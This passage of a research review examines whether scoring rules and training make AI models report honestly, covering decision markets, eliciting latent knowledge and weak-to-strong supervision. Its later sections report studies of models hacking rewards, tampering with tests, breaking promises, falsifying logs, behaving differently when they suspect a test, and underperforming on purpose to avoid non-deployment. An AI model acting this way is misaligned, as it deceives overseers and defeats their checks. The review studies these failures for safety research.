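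### Forecasts that choose between options

Lovén and Tarkoma's model scores the agent whether or not it gets approval. In practice, people often never learn how an option they rejected would have turned out.

Suppose a company asks a forecaster how likely each of two suppliers is to deliver on time. It hires the one she rates more likely to deliver, and uses the Brier score to penalize only her forecast for that supplier. Her credence is 0.6 for supplier A and 0.1 for supplier B. If she reports both honestly, the company hires A and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she instead says 0.05 for A, the company hires B, her false forecast about A is never scored, and her expected penalty falls to 0.09. She prefers that the company hire the worse supplier because its failure is easier to predict. She has this incentive to lie even though her forecast doesn't change either supplier's chance of delivering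 on time, unlike a forecast that causes a bank run.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 in *decision markets*, where forecasters take turns updating a public forecast for each option, and the organiser cancels the payments for options that aren't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

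The market pays her for improving the forecast of the chosen option. If she corrects the forecast for solar and leaves the one for wind unchanged, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. Her lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

Learning systems can discover this strategy by themselves. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes simulations in which a single agent learned from its rewards while the decision-maker always chose the option with the best forecast. After one of the signals it could receive, the agent learned to report probabilities that were too low, much as Othman and Sandholm had predicted. The agent was far simpler than a language model, so the experiment doesn't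 show that a language model would learn the same strategy.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that to reward honest forecasts for every option, the decision-maker must give every option some chance of being chosen. The company could hire the supplier with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divide the Brier penalty by the probability of the choice it made. If the forecaster is honest, her expected penalty is

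0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

The probabilities cancel out, so she no longer gains by changing which supplier the company prefers. Reporting 0.05 for A would now raise her expected penalty to about 0.63.

This honesty requires the company to sometimes hire a supplier it expects to fail. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes, the company can still give the better options a high probability. But the penalty after an unlikely choice is then 20 times the ordinary penalty if the choice had a 5% chance, and 1,000 times if it had a 0.1% chance. Such rare, large penalties would probably also make a model harder to train.

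*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of something that people can observe whichever option they choose. For example, both suppliers could complete a small trial order, and the company could score forecasts of the trials. It could then always hire the supplier with the better forecast. This helps only if success in the trial predicts success in the full contract well.

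Choosing at random is unsuitable when an option could be disastrous. A developer couldn't reasonably promise even a 0.1% chance of releasing a system that a model considers dangerous. Tests on a contained version might serve as a proxy for release, but they would miss dangers that appear only afterward.

### Paying for good recommendations

The company may not need a forecast for every supplier if it can get an honest recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker who wants the highest expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without choosing at random. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which scores reward both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of what will happen if the company follows it.

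An ordinary proper score doesn't ensure that an expert recommends the best project. Suppose the project with the best average result has four equally likely outcomes, while another project is certain to fail. Under the Brier score, in the form where higher is better and a perfect forecast earns 1, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the first project and 1 for the second. The expert therefore scores higher by recommending the project that will fail.

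Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a score never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward the expert for revealing only the expected value of the recommended action's results. It generally can't also strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting how uncertain that value is or how likely a particular result is. A company that fears a particular disaster therefore has to include the loss from that disaster when it measures the project's value.

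They also show that every suitable score amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In a simple version, an expert who reports an expected value of m gets m shares for a total price of m²/2, and each share pays whatever the project turns out to be worth. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one is worth 0:

| Recommendation and report | Expected payment from shares | Price | Expected profit |
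|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, 0.6 (honest) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Supplier A, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Supplier B, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The expert does best to recommend A and report its value honestly. The price schedule must be the same for every recommendation, or he might choose the supplier with the cheaper shares. If there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because that would give them a reason to want it to fail.

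Twice this expert's profit equals the RLCR reward, where the model's answer is the expert's recommendation and the model's stated confidence is the number of shares the expert buys in that answer.

The result suggests that a model that makes purchases for a user should be rewarded according to the value of the purchase to the user, which gives it a reason to choose well. If its reward depended on how accurately it predicts delivery dates, it could gain by choosing a reliably slow seller. Even when the reward depends on value, a commission can still distort the model's choice. In the supplier example, a commission of 0.1 from supplier B would not change the expert's recommendation, but one of 0.2 would.

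### Contests between forecasters

Competition can also make honest forecasters exaggerate. Suppose ten forecasters each believe an event has probability 0.7, and a single prize goes to the one with the best score. If they all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 0.8 instead, she wins outright if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 70%. Her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. Unlike a forecaster who dislikes risk, she benefits from a more variable score, because second place wins nothing.

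Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning. If an event has a 50% chance and she reports 50% while her two rivals report 40% and 60%, one of them will always beat her.

Real contests have similar problems. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that Metaculus tournaments, which paid the top few forecasters, rewarded distorted probabilities and discouraged people from sharing information. One leading forecaster said they had commented less over time after realising they were better off not sharing. A similar incentive could affect models under Hudson's zero-sum scoring, since each model gains when the others do worse.

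Contestants can also gain by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 should skip every question on which her credence is between 0.2 and 0.8 to improve her average, even if she knows the exact probability. A developer who compares models by their average scores should therefore make them all answer the same questions.

### A lottery that restores honesty

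Witkowski and colleagues replace the single comparison with a lottery for each event. A forecaster's chance of winning a lottery depends on how far her proper score for that event is above or below the average of the others' scores. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, honest reporting gives her the best chance of winning each lottery, and so the best chance of winning the prize.

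In the example with ten forecasters and one event, each honest forecaster has a 10% chance of being chosen. If one of them reports 0.8, her average chance falls to 9.9%. The incentive to be honest and the advantage of being more accurate are both small. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but getting close to 1 can take very many events.

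Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that forecast events, each with a 70% chance of happening. One model always says 0.7 and the other always says 0.8. To have a 95% chance of choosing the honest model, the developer would need about 27,000 questions with the lottery, but only about 230 by comparing average scores. The lottery's extra randomness makes the comparison less reliable, so it is worth using only if the models might change their reports in order to win.

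Short tests can favour exaggeration even if neither model is trying to win. In the same example, the model that reports 0.8 gets the better average score 70% of the time on a single question, about 24% on 20 questions, and 11% on 100. The risk is greater when a developer tests many versions and keeps the one with the best score, since each exaggerating version has its own chance of scoring well by luck.

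## Does training on checkable questions produce honest answers to uncheckable ones?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model maximises its expected score on each scored question only by reporting its beliefs honestly. When trainers can't score a question, every answer gets the same reward, so the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the questions they did score.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows about things its questioners cannot observe. The obvious approach is to train it on questions people can answer confidently and hope it stays honest on the rest.

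### Two reporters with the same score

In their main example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve sequences that seem to keep the diamond safe. One sequence might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. If the predictor correctly forecasts a video of the fake, it has presumably inferred that the diamond will be gone, although the video doesn't show this.

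The developers therefore train a *reporter* to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They use simple cases in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. At least two reporters would get full marks:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

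When the video shows a fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Asking for probabilities and applying the Brier score would not favor the direct translator. If people judged every training case correctly, the two reporters would give the same probabilities in training and receive the same penalties. If people made mistakes, the human simulator would score better because it would copy their mistakes.

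### A weather report without sunshine

Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem. In their example, a system reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers reward it for correct answers about those measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward can't depend on whether the sun shone. The system may still be able to infer whether it did, and the developers want its best guess. In this setup, an answer counts as honest if the system considers no other answer more probable.

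Their first theorem gives two conditions under which honest answers are also true. The system's observations must settle the question, giving the correct answer a probability of 1. The system must also be *robustly capable*, meaning it earns the highest possible reward even when conditions change, for example when the reports come from a hotter country. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that a system close to this standard has a nearly correct causal model of its environment. Once the errors in the system's probabilities fall below one half, it gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is true.

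The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Temperature, rainfall and wind rarely determine whether the sun shone, and if they indicate an 80% chance of sunshine, the honest answer will be wrong one time in five. The theorem also assumes that answers don't affect what the questions are about, so it doesn't cover self-fulfilling forecasts.

The second theorem concerns evaluators who make predictable mistakes in training. Suppose they judge every dry day to be sunny, although cold dry days are usually overcast. A robustly capable system will then answer "sunny" on cold dry days, because that answer earns the reward. This holds for every robustly capable system, so greater capability makes dishonesty more certain.

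Random mistakes do less harm. If evaluators misjudge a random 10% of questions, the system's best guess still has the highest expected reward, but the mistakes distort the probabilities it reports. A system that is 99% sure of an answer expects the evaluators to agree with it only 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2% of the time, so under a proper score its best report is 89.2%.

### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

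The main theorem assumes that evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training procedure is *indifferent* between all systems that are robustly capable in training, it may produce a system that gives the evaluators' answer instead of its own.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluators' verdict. In training these always coincide, so the same behaviour is best for both. A system that competently pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent procedure could produce it. When the evaluators are wrong, this system repeats their error even if its own model of the world is correct.

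For example, suppose the evaluators rely on a wind gauge that works throughout training and later jams at zero. An honest system and a system that simulates the evaluators both get perfect scores until the gauge jams. On a windy day after that, the honest system answers "windy" if it knows about the jam and can detect the wind from other evidence, but the system that simulates the evaluators answers "no wind".

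### How much the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The theorem is narrower because it also assumes that the strategy is indifferent between two systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, but the proof still shows that perfect scores on checkable questions alone can't rule out the simulator.

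Training that rewards only behaviour may still tend to produce honest systems. It starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, which might lead to a direct translator nearly every time. The theorem gives no probabilities, so as far as it shows, the chance of getting a human simulator could be 99% or one in a million. To estimate that chance, developers need evidence or a theory about which systems training tends to produce.

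The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals as well as its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), for example, looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that track the truth even when its answers are false.

The theorem makes the problem too easy in one respect, because it assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In the vault, people might think of the diamond as "in the room" or "stolen", while the predictor represents what occupies each point in space. An honest reporter then has to translate between the two descriptions, and people can check the translation only in cases they understand.

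### Making the human simulator fail

Developers could try to distinguish the two reporters with labels from someone who knows more than the observers. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would make mistakes in training. But a reporter could instead simulate a far more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a person might devise. That reporter would do well in training and still miss tricks that no person would think of.

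Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without revealing what the predictor knows. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

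Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that work no matter how capable models become. We therefore can't infer from their counterexamples how often a method would fail in practice.

Newer proposals also try to give the trainers an advantage. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a model to review its own answers honestly. A second model writes the training reviews, and it sees the hidden instructions behind each answer and knows which were meant to bias the answer. This is meant to keep the first model from succeeding by imitating an outsider who sees only the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments labeled by the quality of the evaluator, then asking it to answer for an "ideal" evaluator. No ideal evaluator supplies feedback, so the model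 must extrapolate beyond the best real one, and the developers can't check whether it extrapolates to the truth.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Experiments can at least show whether training carries over from easy questions to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four sets of questions with known answers. The comparisons included training on grade 3–5 science and testing on grade 8 science, going from high-school to college science, and going from arithmetic problems with 2–3 steps to ones with 6–11. Most of the main results come from Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model.

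They compared models that had seen easy examples, hard examples or none, always testing them on hard questions. Their measure was

(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy without examples) ÷ (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy without examples).

If accuracy is 50% without examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones cost more to collect or had more labeling errors. Performance sometimes began to decline when the gap in difficulty was large.

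The researchers suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. The results are evidence against one bad outcome, in which a model trained on schoolchildren's questions learns to answer as a schoolchild would. They don't show whether the model answers honestly or as an expert would, because experts also knew the answers to the hard questions.

Calibration has carried over less well. The RLCR model described earlier was much worse calibrated on unfamiliar datasets than on its training dataset.

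### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach allows for mistakes by the supervisor. In a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, summarised in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model learned from labels produced by a GPT-2-level model. It did better than its supervisor and closed a substantial part of the gap between the two. The experiment was meant to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

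The result is surprising because the strong model was trained to reproduce the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. One explanation summarised in the 2026 paper is that training stops before the strong model has fully learned the weak model's errors. If so, the method works because the strong model falls short of the optimum, whereas an incentive guarantee applies only to a reporter at or near the optimum. Under the second theorem of Friedl and colleagues, a strong model that fully optimised for agreement with the weak model would copy every mistake it could predict.

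Later work has improved the method without removing this weakness. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. The gap can widen sharply when the questions change, because confidently wrong labels can destabilise the student's learning. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most studies assume clean data, while real supervisors and data often have systematic biases. A human simulator would learn those biases.

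### Training on answers that fit together

If human labels may teach a model to imitate people, developers could leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label questions themselves using a method called *internal coherence maximization*, or ICM. Given a set of claims, ICM searches for true-or-false labels that maximise

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

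The model itself supplies the probabilities, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. The second part prevents shortcuts such as labelling everything true, since two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then labels or relabels one claim at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

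| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

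The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments on copies of the data with the correct labels removed, and one researcher reproduced the findings with separate code.

The blog test is the most relevant here because people were right only about 60% of the time. A model that imitated their judgments would have scored about the same, so the 79.7% shows that ICM drew out knowledge the human judges lacked. But ICM didn't reward the model for matching human judgments, so the test doesn't show what a model would learn from trainers who did.

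ICM cannot find a pattern the model doesn't already associate with the task. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

Coherence also has the same weakness as peer prediction, since false answers can support one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) justifies methods like ICM by treating the original language model as the best available guide to which sets of answers are probable, because it learned from the most data. But most of that data is human writing, so on a question that most people get wrong, the popular error could fit the model's other answers better than the truth does.

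### When another pattern stands out more

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what happens when truth isn't the most prominent pattern in the data. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with methods that either prompt the model or decode its internal activity. Some methods used no labels, and one learned from easy questions about which of two numbers is larger.

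In one test, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The researchers also tried to detect malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. The method trained on comparing numbers reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one. No other method exceeded 75%.

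Finally, they mixed mathematical claims with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident answers on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the opinions. On the researchers' measure, a method scores 50% if its confidence is the same for both kinds of claim and 100% if its confidence separates them perfectly. Every method that lacked the right labels scored below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some tests but didn't solve any of the problems reliably.

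These results don't refute Wen and colleagues, because Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM, fine-tune models, or test weak-to-strong training. Newer models may also represent truth more prominently than Llama 3.1 does. However, Canavan and colleagues did test a method that needs less compute than ICM and whose labels were about as accurate in earlier work. A developer who uses such a method on an uncheckable question can't measure its accuracy to find out whether it has failed.

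### What an answer key can't test

All these experiments measure accuracy against answers the experimenters already have. Such a test can detect a model that imitates a poorly informed evaluator, as the blog test would have, but not one that imitates whoever wrote the answer key, because that model would get the same score as an honest one.

A more direct test would hide information from the evaluators but not from the experimenters. For example, the evaluators could reward answers about a simulated vault after seeing only the camera's view. The experimenters, who know where the diamond is, could keep all cases in which the camera misleads out of training, then ask the model about them. Honest answers would be evidence that the training favours direct translators. However, the experimenters can check these answers, and the model might behave differently on questions that nobody can check.

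### Questions that resolve late

Some questions can't be checked now but can be later. A developer who trains a model on forecasts for 2040 could wait for the answers, but must be careful about which ones become available first.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions about whether various officials will leave office within 100 days. After 10 days, the only questions with known answers are those about officials who have already left. Training on these alone will reward the model for predicting that every official will leave.

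Sempere and Lawsen found a subtler form of this problem on forecasting platforms that average a forecaster's daily penalties over the life of a question. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a prime minister will leave on day 10, and that otherwise he will stay for all 100 days. If he leaves, her forecasts from the first ten days determine her whole score. If he stays, they determine only a tenth of it. Her best forecast for those days is therefore

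0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%.

Forecasts on a real question about Thailand's prime minister looked broadly consistent with this incentive. Developers can avoid the problem by waiting until the deadline for every question and giving early and late answers the same weight.

### Scoring a forecast by a later forecast

When waiting is impractical, a developer can score a forecast against a better-informed one made later. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.7, and she thinks new evidence will move a later forecast to 0.9 with probability 0.6 or to 0.4 with probability 0.4. The average of these is 0.7, as it must be if she expects the later forecaster to share her information and respond sensibly to whatever else turns up. If p is her credence, q her report and r the later forecast, her expected squared error is

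(q − p)² + the variance of r.

She can't change the variance, so her best report is 0.7. Reporting 0.9 raises her expected penalty from 0.06 to 0.10, the same 0.04 increase as when the actual outcome determines her Brier score.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) designs a market for questions whose answers can't be checked. Forecasters report in turn, and after each report the market closes with some probability. All but a few forecasters receive a log score that uses the final forecast in place of the outcome. The design depends on the final forecaster having more information than those scored against her forecast.

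That condition may fail for the systems that developers most want to question. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7, but it expects later human forecasts to average 0.4 because experts share a misconception. It then minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 0.4, and honestly reporting 0.7 would add 0.09 to that penalty. The score rewards the model for predicting what people will come to believe, which is what a human simulator does.

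There is also little evidence from practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market correctly predicted the results for 75% of the findings. According to the review, this doesn't show that paying by final prices encourages honesty, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results.

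For questions that eventually resolve, a developer can check whether the later forecasts were good substitutes for the outcomes. If forecasts made a year later have repeatedly been biased in one direction, the developer can stop using them or correct for the bias. For questions that never resolve, the developer has to assume that the later forecasters are right on average.

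## Does a model trained on an honest objective become honest?

Even when every training question resolves, a proper score guarantees honesty only from a model with the best possible expected score. Training usually stops at a model whose average score is close to the best, and such a model can still make serious misreports.

### What a nearly perfect score allows

Under the Brier score, reporting q with a credence of p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. Suppose a trained model's average penalty is 0.001 higher than it would be if the model reported every credence honestly. Any of these patterns would produce that excess:

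| Share of questions misreported | Size of each misreport |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 |

Misreporting every credence by 0.03 would rarely matter. But suppose 0.4% of the questions are about whether the model has broken its instructions, and the model reports 40% whenever it is 90% sure that it has. If it answers everything else honestly, its average excess is still only 0.001, and a test of 1,000 questions would include about four of these lies.

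If the average excess is e, the model can misreport by d or more on at most e/d² of the questions. To be sure that misreports of 0.5 or more affect no more than one question in a million, a developer would need an average excess below 0.00000025. Developers can't measure the excess directly, because it depends on the model's credences, which they can't see. The log score doesn't help much, since an average excess of 0.001 nats still allows misreports of 0.5 on nearly 0.2% of questions.

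The limit also applies only to the questions the model trains on, because lies in answer to other questions don't affect its training score.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model trained on a proper score can be nearly calibrated even if training falls short of the optimum. If no gentle adjustment of the model's reports, such as moving every 0.9 down to 0.85, would lower its average Brier penalty by more than 0.001, then its calibration error, on a smoothed measure, is at most about 0.03. The researchers think well-trained neural networks plausibly meet this condition, which would explain why many are well calibrated. Simpler models may not meet it, and can be badly calibrated even after training finds the best score they can achieve.

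This guarantees calibration but not honesty. The model described earlier, which hides its credences by reporting 70% for everything, satisfies the condition perfectly because adjusting that one number can't improve its score.

### When the reward is wrong

A proper score rewards honest forecasts of whatever the scoring system records. If a model reports the probability that its code passes a set of tests, and can also edit the tests, it can make the code pass, report 100% and receive no penalty. Its forecast is honest, but the developer still doesn't know whether the code works.

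Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something the designers did not intend. All the models they tested did this at non-negligible rates in most settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let models tamper with their reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

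It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat in training becomes dishonest more generally. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic found that learning to cheat consistently led to sabotage and other misbehaviour, but a 2026 reproduction on open models found these effects only in some models and runs.

### Goals that happened to fit

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one example (Langosco and colleagues, 2022; Shah and colleagues, 2022), an agent playing a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

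A forecasting model could learn to predict what newspapers will report instead of what will happen. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem depends on a similar ambiguity. However, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that few of the predictors that fit the training data are dangerous.

More varied training helps if it includes cases in which the goals lead to different answers. In the video game, for example, developers could move the coin. But this may not remove the goal of doing whatever earns the reward, because a model with that goal will go to the coin wherever the developers put it.

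### Does the model want a good score?

Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce models that primarily want reward. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot was probably processing information about rubbish at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The robot may later learn that pressing a button produces the reward, but its training hasn't given it a reason to press the button.

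One objection is that training selects models that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as less rubbish on the floor when the reward is for cleaning. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking the reward will strengthen.

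Other researchers think reward-seeking is a likely result of training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and a reward-seeker, unlike a model that wants something else, doesn't have to work out why a high score would help it. In the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a participant cites the writer gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

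More training could also favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps with many kinds of task, while a skill like writing sonnets helps with one. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that training on a broad set of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking in this way.

In a later essay, Turner accepted that he had overlooked how language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reward-seeking thoughts may already be there for training to strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously as a model's main goal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

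The two views imply different problems for incentive guarantees. If Turner is right, the theorem doesn't describe the finished model's motives. The model will report honestly only if training on the score gave it honest habits and those habits carry over to new questions. But it may also have no motive to improve its score by starting a bank run or colluding with copies of itself.

If stronger training produces reward-seekers, the theorem describes the model well, but the model's honesty depends on what it believes about the reward. It will exploit any flaw it finds in the score, and it has no reason to be honest once it believes nobody is scoring it. For questions that can be resolved, a developer could keep scoring a random sample of answers, so that the model can't predict which ones will be scored, as with a counterfactual oracle.

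### Changing what a model believes about its reward

A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the reward matches that intent. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the reward (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated system that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

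Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although they couldn't finish the task without it. The researchers ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during capability training and before any safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke their promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
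|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Over training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early one. A developer who tested only under that condition would have wrongly concluded that training was making the model more honest. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

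These versions never went through safety training, so the rates don't measure how often the released o3 broke promises, and newer models have since replaced it. The result also doesn't refute Turner, who would count a model as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. But weaker reward-seeking is enough to cause problems for an incentive guarantee.

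### Behaving well because it might be a test

A model can behave honestly simply because it recognises that it is being trained or tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied o3's written reasoning during the same capability training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks.

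They also compared the model at a late stage of this training with the version OpenAI released after further training. In a test where the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

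The improvement didn't carry over to every kind of dishonesty. In another test, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored too well, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. The rate at which it did so rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Some evidence suggests that general honesty training carries over. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested ways of making dishonest models honest in a range of settings. The best methods were training on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. The models made statements they believed to be false, but a method that works on them might not work on a model that knows the training is meant to make it honest.

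### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using a separate reward for honesty to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model writes a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty only. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps its original reward and can earn another by admitting it.

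The reward model has no correct answers to check reports against, so a proper scoring rule can't guarantee honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will still get more reward because admitting to cheating is easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a trick, so it does better by using the trick. Suppose also that a false confession would fool the reward model 50% of the time. The model can then get more reward by showing how the trick worked, provided that the reward model accepts this honest confession more than 50% of the time.

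This argument depends on the evidence available to the judge. Fooling a test usually leaves evidence in the code, but a model that deliberately gave weak advice might have no similar evidence to point to, and a judge might accept "I did my best" as readily as the truth.

OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task required sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had broken the instructions.

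On a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher, and depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, and 44% if it had misbehaved in 10%.

OpenAI said almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These confessions were honest but false. Barak and colleagues later reported that a newer version appeared to confess less fully after training than before in a test where high scores would prevent deployment. When it confessed less fully, it usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score. The researchers called these cases borderline, but the omission matters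 because a reader who doesn't know the motive could mistake sabotage for ordinary error.

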